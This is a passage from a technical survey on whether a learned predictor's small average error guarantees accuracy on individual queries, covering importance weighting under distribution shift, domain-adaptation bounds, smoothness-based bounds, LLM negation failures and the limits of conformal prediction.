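The last column gives the highest deployment average that any predictor with this ε could have. It occurs when the predictor has the maximum loss on the 0.01% of training queries with the highest ratios and no loss elsewhere. With 100 numbers, the bounds of 0.90 and 0.56 are loose, but the average loss can still rise greatly, because the queries that make up that 0.01% in training make up almost a quarter of queries in deployment. With 1,000 numbers, they make up nearly all of them.

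### Transfer to a single query

Asking only questions from a class of frequency p is a special case of transfer, in which λ is π restricted to that class. The ratio is then 1/p inside the class and 0 outside, so the largest-ratio bound becomes ε/p, the class bound derived earlier. In the other two bounds, 1 + χ² = 1/p and D = ln(1/p).

If the class is a single query x, the ratio is 1/π(x), which grows without limit as π(x) approaches zero. A per-query guarantee is a transfer guarantee for a distribution concentrated on one query. A guarantee on the average under every possible λ would include all such distributions, so it would be a guarantee for every query. Deployment queries can be nearly this concentrated when an optimiser selects them.

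### Weighting the examples

A tester with labelled queries from π can also use the transfer identity to estimate the deployment loss, by multiplying each loss by w(x) and taking the average. This is *importance weighting*, and developers can also train on the weighted losses. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, note that the weighted average is correct in expectation, but show that it can fail badly on a finite sample.

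For a loss between 0 and 1 and n labelled queries, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

deployment loss ≤ weighted average + 2W ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2(1 + χ²) ln(1/δ)/n).

Without a shift, about 60,000 queries make the two added terms small enough for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. For the class that grows from 0.1% to 10% of queries, 1 + χ² is 10.8, and the same margin takes about 690,000 queries. A lower bound in the paper shows that the error does depend on χ². If one of the candidate predictors is always wrong, there is at least a fixed, small probability that some predictor's estimate is off by √(χ²/(4n)) or more. When the ratio has no maximum but χ² is finite, a guarantee still holds, but its margin shrinks more slowly with n.

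If the training queries cover too narrow a range, χ² can be infinite. When both query distributions are bell curves, χ² is finite only if the training curve's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the deployment curve's. Cortes and colleagues tested this on an artificial classification task. At a ratio of 0.75, the error with importance weighting fell quickly as they added data. At 0.3, it was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples, because a few extreme points had nearly all the weight.

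In the example with 100 numbers per query, the median weight is 0.011, and 0.13% of training queries carry half of the total weight. A sample of 500 queries has about an even chance of containing none of these. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that accurate estimation takes roughly e^D samples, often far fewer than the variance suggests, provided that ln w doesn't vary too much around its mean. With 100 numbers, e^D is about 90, but ln w has a standard deviation of 3, so the requirement could easily be 20 times higher. With 1,000 numbers, e^D is about 3 × 10^19. The quantity that determines the required sample size depends partly on the losses being averaged. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a requirement of order χ² for a class of functions when χ² is finite.

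The error is worrying for safety tests because it tends to make the predictor look better than it is. If the loss is 1 on every query and the sample is much too small, the weighted estimate will probably be well below 1. According to Chatterjee and Diaconis, the sample's variance is an unreliable warning of this problem. A sample that lacks the heavily weighted queries will also show little variation in its weights.

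To estimate the frequency of a rare failure to within a small relative error, the tester must replace D with the divergence from the failing deployment queries to π. With no shift and a failure rate of r, the tester needs about 1/r samples, in line with the 3/n rule. If the failing queries are all 100 times as common in deployment as in training, the tester needs 100 times as many samples. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this result and tries to close the remaining gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions.

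Weighting the training loss may also help less than expected. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), with unlimited data it helps only if the model cannot represent the correct answers. A predictor with zero excess loss on every query is optimal under both π and λ, so the weights make no difference. They matter for a limited model because it has to give up accuracy on some queries to gain it on others.

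### Estimating the ratio

So far the ratios were known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from samples of training and deployment queries. One method is to pool equal numbers of both and train a classifier to output the probability e(x) that a query came from deployment. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio is then

w(x) = e(x)/(1 − e(x)).

Small errors in e(x) become large errors in the ratio when e(x) is close to 1. If the correct value is 0.9999 and the classifier outputs 0.999, the estimated ratio is 999 instead of 9,999. This mistake has an excess loss of only 0.0007 nats, so training does little to correct it. The classifier is itself a learned predictor with an average guarantee, but the developer needs it to be accurate on the queries that are rare in training. Weighted conformal prediction, which constructs prediction sets under a known shift, depends on the same ratios.

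Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare treated and untreated patients whose records differ. Many of their methods assume *strict overlap*, which requires every patient's probability of treatment to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding this assumption is when the records contain many variables. If we treat deployment queries as the treated patients and training queries as the untreated ones, strict overlap is equivalent to upper and lower bounds on the density ratio. With equal numbers of each and η = 0.01, the ratio must stay between 1/99 and 99.

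The limit on the ratio also caps the divergence D at

(1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η),

or 4.5 nats, however many features a query has. But D is a sum with one non-negative term per feature, namely the new information that the feature provides about where the query came from, given the features before it. With 10,000 features, the average term can be at most 0.00045 nats. If the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their means can differ by at most about 0.1 on average. Strict overlap also means that no classifier can tell training from deployment queries with more than 99% accuracy, so a developer who builds a better one has shown that the assumption fails.

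Overlap is easier to satisfy when the two distributions differ in only a few features. If deployment changes how often each of 50 topics comes up, but not the mix of questions within each topic, the ratio depends only on the topic, and the developer needs to estimate only 50 numbers. In practice, the mix of questions within topics usually changes too, at least slightly.

Leaving features out also causes a problem, because covariate shift is most plausible when x contains everything that affects the answer. But each added feature makes training and deployment queries easier to tell apart. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same conflict in medical and social research. The conflict is severe for text. If each of the 1,000 tokens in a query adds 0.01 nats of information about the query's origin, D is 10 nats, and importance weighting needs on the order of 22,000 samples.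 The Kullback–Leibler bound is already vacuous at that value of D for ε = 0.0001 and B = 1.

### Language models under shift

Language models reduce a text to a list of numbers, and an estimated ratio can reflect only the differences between texts that those numbers preserve. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested the consequences on GPT-4.1. They used its results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate its performance on two altered versions, one that kept the logic of each problem and one that changed it. Their estimates, which combined importance weighting with a second model that predicts the loss, were too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the one with changed logic.

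They also estimated the mean squared ratio, which equals 1 + χ². For the problems with changed logic, most of the older text representations gave a value close to 1, which would mean that these problems had the same distribution as the originals. GPT-4.1's representation gave a much larger value. A low estimated χ² can therefore mean either that the queries have hardly changed or that the representation has missed the change. One simple word-based representation gave a large negative value, which is impossible for the mean of a square and can indicate a severe lack of overlap. The researchers bound the error from omitted information, but the bound depends on how much that information matters, which they could infer only by using answers to the altered problems.

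Time alone produces a measurable shift. Thomas and colleagues trained separate 411-million-parameter models on web text from single years and tested each model on the other years. They subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year to correct for some years being harder to predict. The remaining loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it was larger when the test text was newer than the training text, which is the case that matters in deployment. The experiment doesn't separate new queries from changed answers, so covariate shift may explain only part of the loss.

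Old test results also become less informative. Across 19 open models and 12 dated collections of tasks, predicting next year's score from the latest year alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the mean of all past years. Older evaluations were especially prone to large errors. But a shift does not always make a model perform worse. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse on newer items in a test of predicting scientific citations but better on newer questions about the news.

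Changes in who asks the queries can matter more than the passage of time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three models on real prompts from particular periods, user groups or places, and tested them on prompts from others. GPT-4o judged each model against one trained on prompts like those in the test.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts (1 = identical) | Lost | Won |
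|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The models lost 73% of comparisons overall, but this figure doesn't measure how much accuracy fell. A judge that reliably detects small differences could produce a lopsided score even if the losing answers were nearly as good. The models lost twice as often across user groups as across time periods, even though prompts from different groups were slightly more similar. This may be partly because both models in the time comparison trained on the earlier months and so shared some data. Still, a developer could not have predicted these results from the similarity scores alone.

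### Replacing the ratio with a discrepancy

The ratio bounds have to allow for a predictor whose errors fall exactly where the ratio is highest. A particular kind of model may be unable to make errors in that pattern. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use this to derive a bound without density ratios. Their theory concerns rules that answer yes or no, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. For a set H of rules that training could produce, let the *discrepancy* be the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. Then every rule in H satisfies

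deployment error ≤ training error + discrepancy + γ,

where γ is the lowest total of training and deployment error that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares the trained rule h with the rule h* that achieves this lowest total. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds the rate in training by at most the discrepancy. In training, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus the discrepancy plus γ, where γ is the sum of h*'s training and deployment errors.

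In the example with 1,000 shifted numbers per query, the ratio bounds are vacuous. But if every rule in H compares only the first number with a threshold, the discrepancy is 0.12, because shifts in the other 999 numbers cannot affect any answer. If H instead contains all linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, the discrepancy is 0.87 with only 100 numbers. Because the discrepancy is added to the training error, better training cannot bring the bound below it. With a discrepancy of 0.12, reducing the training error from 1% to 0.01% lowers the bound by only about one percentage point, whereas a ratio bound tends to zero as ε does.

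Training a classifier to distinguish training queries from deployment queries gives an estimate of the discrepancy without requiring answers. The sampling error depends on the *VC dimension* of H, a measure of how many patterns of answers its rules can produce. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million queries from each distribution, the guarantee must still include a margin of 0.22 for this error. Estimating γ requires answers from deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that transfer may fail even when the query distributions are identical, because the correct answers may have changed.

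This theory is also poorly suited to a predictor that reports probabilities. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the bounds are practical only when each input has a definite label. If yes and no are equally likely for every query, any yes/no rule is wrong half the time under both distributions, so γ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

For a single query x, the discrepancy is close to 1 whenever H contains two rules that agree on almost all training queries but give different answers to x. A large neural network can represent many such pairs. The bound is informative at x only if H is restricted enough that any two rules that agree across the training queries also agree on x.

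## When do smoothness and input density give a bound at every point?

A bound on the average error can imply a bound at a single query if something limits how much the predictor's error varies from one query to the next. The most familiar such limit is smoothness. If a weather model overstates the chance of rain in one village by 30 percentage points, it probably overstates it in the next village too. A large error at one query then comes with errors at nearby queries, which raise the average if π often produces queries from that area.

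To make this exact, describe each query by d numbers, so that it is a point in d-dimensional space, and let e(x) = |Q(x) − P(x)| be the error in the probability. The argument needs two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The error e changes by at most K per unit of distance. The smallest such K is the *Lipschitz constant* of e.
- **Density.** Near the point of interest, the probability density of π is at least c.

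In this section ε is the average of e under π. It is an average absolute error, not an average excess log loss.

Suppose the error at some point is M. At distance r from that point it is still at least M − Kr, which stays positive out to a distance of M/K. This lower limit has the shape of a cone with height M, standing on a ball of radius M/K. The volume of a cone is its base times its height divided by d + 1, as with a triangle (one half) or an ordinary cone (one third). If V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the base is V(M/K)^d, so

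ε ≥ c · V(M/K)^d · M/(d + 1) = cVM^(d+1)/((d + 1)K^d).

Solving for M gives

M ≤ [(d + 1)K^d ε/(cV)]^(1/(d+1)).

The table shows this for K = 1 and a uniform density on a cube with side length 1, so c = 1. The second column gives the largest possible error at an interior point, meaning one whose ball fits entirely inside the cube.

| Dimensions | Largest interior error at ε = 0.0001 | ε needed to keep the error below 0.1 |
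|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9 × 10^−7 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 2 × 10^−12 |
| 100 | none (formula gives 2.4) | 2 × 10^−143 |

The conversion is useful in one dimension. In ten dimensions, a predictor with an average error of 0.0001 can be wrong by 0.49 at the centre of the cube. In a hundred dimensions, the formula gives a bound above 1, which doesn't constrain the error in a probability. The bound weakens because a ball fills very little of a high-dimensional cube. An error of 0.5 at the centre of the 100-dimensional cube, fading at the maximum slope, adds only about 10^−72 to the average. The bound is weaker still near the boundary. At a corner of the ten-dimensional cube, only 1/1,024 of the ball lies inside the cube, so the limit rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

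A developer who knows the average excess log loss can use a squared version of the argument. By Pinsker's inequality, an average excess of 0.0001 nats implies a mean squared error s of at most 0.00005. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, integrate the square of the cone, and in flat space their calculation gives

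M^(d+2) ≤ (d + 1)(d + 2)K^d s/(2cV).

With c = K = 1, the largest interior error is 0.042 in one dimension and 0.30 in five dimensions, somewhat larger than the 0.01 and 0.22 in the table.

### A spike and a gap

Without a limit on K, any positive average error, however small, allows a large error at a given point, because the error can spike over a narrow interval. Suppose d = 1 and the predictor is perfect except on an interval of width 0.0004, where its error rises to 0.5 and falls back to zero. The average error is 0.0001. The slope is 2,500, and with K = 2,500 the bound gives exactly 0.5, so no smaller bound follows from these assumptions. A spike a hundred times narrower has the same peak but an average error of 0.000001.

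Without density, the predictor can be wrong where π produces no queries. Suppose π never produces a query between 0.3 and 0.7, and K = 1. The error can reach 0.2 in the middle of the gap while the average stays at zero. Smoothness alone limits the error to K times the distance from the nearest point where the predictor is right, so with K = 5 the error in the middle could reach 1. A low density is nearly as bad as none. In one dimension the bound is √(Kε/c), so at K = 1 and ε = 0.0001 the limit is 0.01 for a density of 1, 0.1 for a density of 0.01, and 1 for a density of 0.0001. Deployment queries can also have a very large density ratio in these low-density regions.

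K describes the difference between Q and P, so a smooth predictor isn't enough. If Q changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and P by at most 2, the error changes by at most 5 per unit. A developer can learn about Q by inspecting the network, but the smoothness of P is a fact about the world. Other structure, such as an algebraic identity that the correct answers obey, can also relate the answers to different queries, but it too is an assumption about P.

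### Why estimation theory looks more favourable

Statisticians have a result that seems to contradict the table. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, compares the average and worst errors that the best possible method achieves when it estimates a p-times differentiable function of d variables from n noisy examples. Apart from constant factors, the root-mean-square error shrinks as n^(−r) and the worst-point error as (n/ln n)^(−r), where

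r = p/(2p + d).

The two differ only by a factor that is a power of ln n. With p = 2, d = 1 and a million examples, this factor is about 2.9, and it is closer to 1 in higher dimensions.

The cone bound covers every predictor with a given average error, including one whose error is all in one place, whereas Stone's result covers the best method, which spreads its error evenly. For example, a method might divide the space into small cells and estimate the probability in each cell by the share of "yes" outcomes there. If every cell contains about the same number of examples, the chance errors are of similar size, and the largest of 1,000 is usually less than four times their standard deviation. A developer who knows only that a predictor has a small average error can't assume that its errors follow this pattern.

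The result also has demanding conditions. For the error at a single point, Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, assumes that the examples are independent draws, the function is smooth near the point, the noise has bounded variance, and the density of inputs near the point is bounded above and stays above some positive minimum. Stone writes that the rate probably can't be achieved if the density falls to zero at the point. The result covers yes/no outcomes as long as the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, which excludes many questions about rare hazards.

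The rate becomes very slow in high dimensions, both for the average error and for the error at the worst point. With p = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension, 128 times in ten and 4.5 × 10^15 times in a hundred. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) restates that this rate is optimal, so only further assumptions about the function can improve it. One such assumption is that the function is a sum of functions of one variable each.

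Standard neural-network training doesn't give the same assurance at the worst point. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy function of one variable. The network's mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. By the cone bound for a uniform density in one dimension, an interior error of that size requires the error to have a slope of at least about 13 somewhere. The function's slope exceeds 30 in places, so the bound easily allows an error this large.

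Berner and colleagues also prove that the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error at every point can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we know only that the target is a network of a given size with limited weights. For a network with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, any method needs about 10^160 samples to guarantee an error below 1/1,024 at every point, even if it can choose the samples and they contain no noise. The number needed to guarantee a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The theorem covers the worst target of this kind, and Berner and colleagues allow that a method could do much better if it could use more knowledge about the target.

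*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) shows that changing the training objective can restore Stone's worst-point rate for smooth functions. *Adversarial training* penalises the network's largest error near each training input instead of the error at the input itself, so a spike next to a training input raises the objective. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't converge to the right function, because it pushes the network to give the same outcome throughout each neighbourhood. Imaizumi corrects this by first estimating a smoothed outcome for every point. The proof assumes that the input density has a positive minimum over the whole cube, and the rate is still slow in high dimensions.

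### How smooth are trained networks?

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is computationally hard, so researchers use two kinds of estimate. A *certified* constant is an upper bound, usually the product of bounds for each layer. A *measured* constant is the steepest slope found at a sample of inputs. For image classifiers, Finlay and colleagues obtained values between 10^12 and 10^23 by multiplying weight norms, but the slopes they measured on test images were usually close to 1 and at most 14.

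The true maximum slope lies between the certified and measured figures, a range too wide to settle whether the cone bound applies. The certified figures tend to be too high because they assume that the layers' worst cases coincide, which they rarely do. The measured figures can be far too low because the sample may miss the steepest point, as Finlay and colleagues acknowledge about slopes taken from training data. If a spike is so narrow that random tests miss the error there, they also miss its slope.

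Language models are harder to certify. They are *transformers*, networks that repeatedly combine information from all the tokens in a text in a step called self-attention. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that this step has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, though it has one if the inputs have a limited size, as real inputs do. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) states that, under that restriction, the constant grows with the square root of the text's length, and the constants of successive layers multiply. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the constant for one attention layer by 10, and the constant for a stack of 30 layers by up to 10^30. Some components have small constants. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the operation that turns attention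 scores into weights, passes on at most half of any change in its input, and reports measured constants of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2.

Developers can also enforce a limit during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did so in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by restricting the size of the weights after every update. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a certified constant below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the certified constant rise to 10^264. They think this figure is loose, because the numbers inside the network stayed far below their theoretical limits. But even a true constant of 10 would be too large for the cone bound, which becomes vacuous once K exceeds about 2.2 in ten dimensions with uniform density and ε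 = 0.0001.

*Adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail, show that the steep slopes are real and not just an artefact of loose certificates. Imaizumi describes a well-known case in which adding very fine noise to a photograph of a panda led a network to classify it as a gibbon. Finlay and colleagues used three standard attacks on a classifier of small photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers. The median distances to a misclassified image were between 0.31 and 0.36. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.6% in each. In the common image collections that they checked, the closest images with different labels were about 1 unit apart or more. The network's answer can therefore change over distances too short to change the correct answer.

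Smoother networks resist such attacks better. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with certified constants of 15.2 and 7,618.8. An attacker needed larger changes to fool the one with the smaller constant. A program can also measure the network's slope at each input it receives and reject the input if the slope is too steep. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, this caught at least 96% of standard attacks while rejecting 6% of ordinary images. An attack they designed to avoid steep slopes escaped detection 78% of the time, but it needed much larger changes to the image.

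### When one word reverses the answer

With photographs, the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, but the network's output does not. In language, the correct answer itself often changes abruptly. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, but they lead to opposite answers about whether to prescribe the drug. If distance is the number of changed words, P can change by almost 1 in a single step. A predictor whose output changes little between the two wordings will then be badly wrong about at least one of them.

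Current models make this kind of mistake often. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) built about 105,000 examples by inserting "not" or a similar expression into questions from six existing benchmarks. A model that correctly answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give any other city when asked what is not the capital. The eight models tested repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had first answered correctly. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The questions are unusual, and the tests scored a single answer, not a stated probability. But models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer, so confidence on one query was no evidence of accuracy on its nearest neighbour, the negated version.

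With K = 1 per changed word, the cone bound reduces to the class bound for a single query, M ≤ ε/π(x). The ball has a radius of at most one word, and the lower limit on the error is zero at that distance, so only the query itself contributes to the average. The bound is vacuous for any query with a frequency below ε.

Another distance might work better, but researchers haven't agreed on one for questions. Newhouse and colleagues measure the largest change in any token's list of numbers, while other work compares embeddings of whole texts. If a distance places the two penicillin sentences close together, K is large. To place them far apart, it must already reflect the difference that matters to the answer, and a different question may depend on a different detail. We could define the distance between two queries as the difference between their correct probabilities, which would make P perfectly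 smooth, but we would need to know those probabilities to measure the distance.

The density assumption is also hard to interpret for text. Text queries form a discrete set, so a point between the embeddings of two sentences may not correspond to any sentence. Changing a few words of a sensible question at random usually gives nonsense that π almost never produces.

### Fewer dimensions than the data appear to have

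The usual reply to these objections is the *manifold hypothesis*, the hypothesis that real images and texts lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the lists of numbers that describe them. Similarly, one number gives a train's position on a track that winds through three dimensions. The number of dimensions of the surface is called the *intrinsic dimension*. If it is m, the cone argument can use m in place of d. Finlay and colleagues state their version for this case, provided that the error is small enough for the surface to look nearly flat across the cone. The hypothesis would also explain why networks learn from far fewer examples than Stone's rate requires in d dimensions.

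*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates that the paths a language model's internal activity traces while it reasons have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25, whatever the subject or the size of the model. This is far below the thousands of numbers that describe each state, but still too high for the cone bound to be useful at realistic average errors. With K = c = 1 and an average error of ε = 0.0001, the bound allows an error as large as 0.89 in 20 dimensions, and it is vacuous from 24 dimensions on. For the bound to guarantee an error below 0.1 in 20 dimensions, ε would have to be about 10^−24.

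The estimates of intrinsic dimension are uncertain. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) says that the validity of the manifold hypothesis is debated and that all previous studies obtained different values for different layers of the same network. The hypothesis may also hold for some layers but not for others. According to *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) found through statistical tests that no low-dimensional surface fits the numbers a model first assigns to each token well. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports that the activity in later layers, which takes account of context, does lie near such a surface.

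Measuring distance on a surface inside the network also has limited value. If the network places a question and its negation close together, P is steep there because their correct answers differ, however few dimensions the surface has. A low dimension does not ensure that π covers the whole surface either. For example, training queries may almost never reach the region for a rare disease. Someone can deliberately alter an input to move it off the surface, where the training density is zero and no c is available for the cone bound.

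## Can prediction sets be valid for each input without assumptions?

A smoothness bound depends on assumptions about the correct answers that are hard to justify for questions in natural language. The methods known as *conformal prediction* need almost no assumptions. They replace the single answer with a *prediction set*, a list or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any predictor, however bad, but the 90% is an average over inputs.

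*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor telling a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. A range such as 10 to 15 mmHg, with a 95% chance of being right, is more useful than a single figure of unknown accuracy. The patient wants the 95% to apply to people like her, and much of the theory is about how far that is possible.

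### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version has four steps:

1. Train a predictor on one part of the data and keep n examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score for how badly the prediction fitted the outcome. If the outcome is a number, the score can be the size of the error.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses. This score is the threshold.
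4. For a new input, output every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the errors for nine calibration patients are 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11 mmHg. For 90% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is 11. If the predictor forecasts a fall of 12 mmHg for a tenth patient, her range is 1 to 23. For 80% coverage, the threshold is 8 and the range is 4 to 20. With only eight calibration patients, the position for 90% would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. That is past the end of the list, so the range would have to include every number.

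The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The tenth patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The range misses only if her error is the largest, which has a probability of 1/10. Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives the general result: if no two scores are equal, the coverage lies between

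1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Statisticians call this *marginal coverage*. The proof doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, but a worse predictor has larger errors, which raise the threshold and widen the ranges.

For a yes/no query, the score of an answer can be one minus the probability the predictor assigned to it. The prediction set may contain "yes", "no", both or neither. Coverage refers to the outcome, not to the correct probability P. For example, if every action in some population has a 5% risk of causing harm, the set containing only "no harm" has 95% coverage, even if the predictor put each risk at 0.001%.

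### Two averages in one guarantee

Prediction sets with 90% marginal coverage can always miss the truth for a tenth of inputs, provided they always contain it for the rest. If the missed group is smaller, the other inputs need less coverage to make up for it. In the clinic where 2% of patients are carriers, every carrier could get a wrong range as long as coverage among the other patients was 91.8%. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, point out that when chemists screen possible drugs, the sets could understate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds. *Conditional coverage* would rule out such cases by requiring 90% coverage at each input.

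Uneven coverage also occurs in practice. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's forecasts, a marginal method gave too little coverage to 44% of the high-risk subgroups.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a clinic usually draws only one. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, proves that the coverage from a randomly drawn calibration set is at least as likely to exceed any given level as a draw from a Beta distribution. With nine calibration patients, the chance that the ranges will cover fewer than 80% of future patients is at most about 13% (0.8⁹). With 1,000 patients, coverage is at least about 88.4% with 95% confidence.

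A simpler bound, which Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, credit to Vladimir Vovk, limits the miss rate to

α + √(ln(1/η)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − η. For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this is 13.9%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of missing at most 10% can therefore aim for 6.1%.

This protection against unlucky data is specific to the method. *Full conformal prediction* uses all the data for both training and calibration, and has the same marginal guarantee. But for any continuous distribution of inputs, Bian and Barber construct a learning algorithm with which full conformal prediction can have almost no coverage on some training sets. With a million examples and α = 0.1, this happens for at least 7.7% of training sets, and higher coverage on the others keeps the average at the guaranteed level.

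More calibration data brings the coverage of split conformal prediction close to 90% for almost every calibration set, but it does not make coverage more equal across inputs. Even after calibration on a million patients, coverage among the carriers could still be zero.

### Why no method covers every input

Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions. Barber and colleagues state the theorem for any method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Such a method's prediction set must have infinite expected length at almost every input that individually has zero probability, as every value of a continuous variable does. This is true even when the data are easy to predict.

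The proof compares the real world with a second one that the data can't rule out. The second world is identical except in a tiny neighbourhood of some input x, where an absurd outcome always occurs, such as a fall in blood pressure of 1,000 mmHg. If the neighbourhood contains one input in a billion, a million examples include none from it at least 99.9% of the time, and the method receives the same data in both worlds. In the second world, the method must include the absurd outcome at x at least 90% of the time, so in the real world it must include it at least 89.9% of the time. Shrinking the neighbourhood brings this figure as close to 90% as we like. The same argument works for every outcome, so the set at x must contain each possible number with a probability of at least 90%, and its expected length is infinite.

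By the same argument, each answer to a yes/no query must be in the set with probability at least 90%, so the set contains at least 1.8 of the two answers on average. A program could do equally well without any data by including each answer at random 90% of the time.

Text queries are discrete, so each can have a small positive probability and the theorem does not strictly apply. But the argument hardly changes. If a query has a frequency of one in ten billion, the chance that a million calibration examples include it is at most 0.01%, so every possible answer must be in the query's prediction set at least 89.99% of the time.

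*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a different proof of the impossibility result, rewriting coverage at each input as marginal coverage over another family of distributions. In both proofs, the correct answers can change abruptly near x. Assuming smoothness instead makes conditional coverage achievable in the limit of unlimited data, but achieving it with a finite sample requires further conditions.

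### Every class above a minimum frequency

A weaker requirement is coverage of at least 1 − α within every class of inputs that has a frequency of at least δ. Marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough, because if the overall miss rate is at most αδ, the miss rate within any such class is at most αδ/δ = α. The same arithmetic gives Markov's inequality and the class bound on excess loss. For 90% coverage within every class that has a frequency of at least 1%, the required marginal coverage is 99.9%.

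The table shows the effect of this for α = 0.1. The last two columns compare the range's width with that of an ordinary 90% range, first for errors that follow a bell curve and then for heavy-tailed errors, where the share of errors above t is proportional to 1/t².

| Smallest class covered (δ) | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration examples | Width, bell curve | Width, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
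| 10% | 99% | 99 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.001% | 99.9999% | 999,999 | 3 times | 316 times |

Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing better is possible in general. When inputs are continuous, any method that meets the demand has an average width of at least 1 − α times that of the narrowest ranges with marginal coverage 1 − αδ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the average width is at least 90% of that of the narrowest 99.9% ranges that someone who knows the true distribution could build. The small saving is possible because a method allowed to miss 10% of the time can sometimes output an empty set at random.

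The proof relies on the freedom to choose any class of inputs. Because no two patients have exactly the same continuous inputs, a class can consist of just those patients whose outcomes turned out to be extreme. If 1% of patients have such outcomes, the method must cover 90% of them without knowing in advance who they are, which it can do only by giving everyone a very wide range.

Barber and colleagues therefore also consider restricted collections of classes, such as all groups of patients within some distance of a given patient. Their method gives each patient the widest range required by any sufficiently common class that contains her. Its usefulness depends on the collection's VC dimension, a measure of complexity also used in the theory of domain adaptation. Balls in d-dimensional space have VC dimension d + 1. For photographs described by 3,072 numbers, 1,500 examples are too few to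 improve on the trivial solution, at least if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. For δ = 1%, the theorem that guarantees nearly optimal ranges would need well over 100 million examples, ignoring an unspecified constant.

### Classes named in advance

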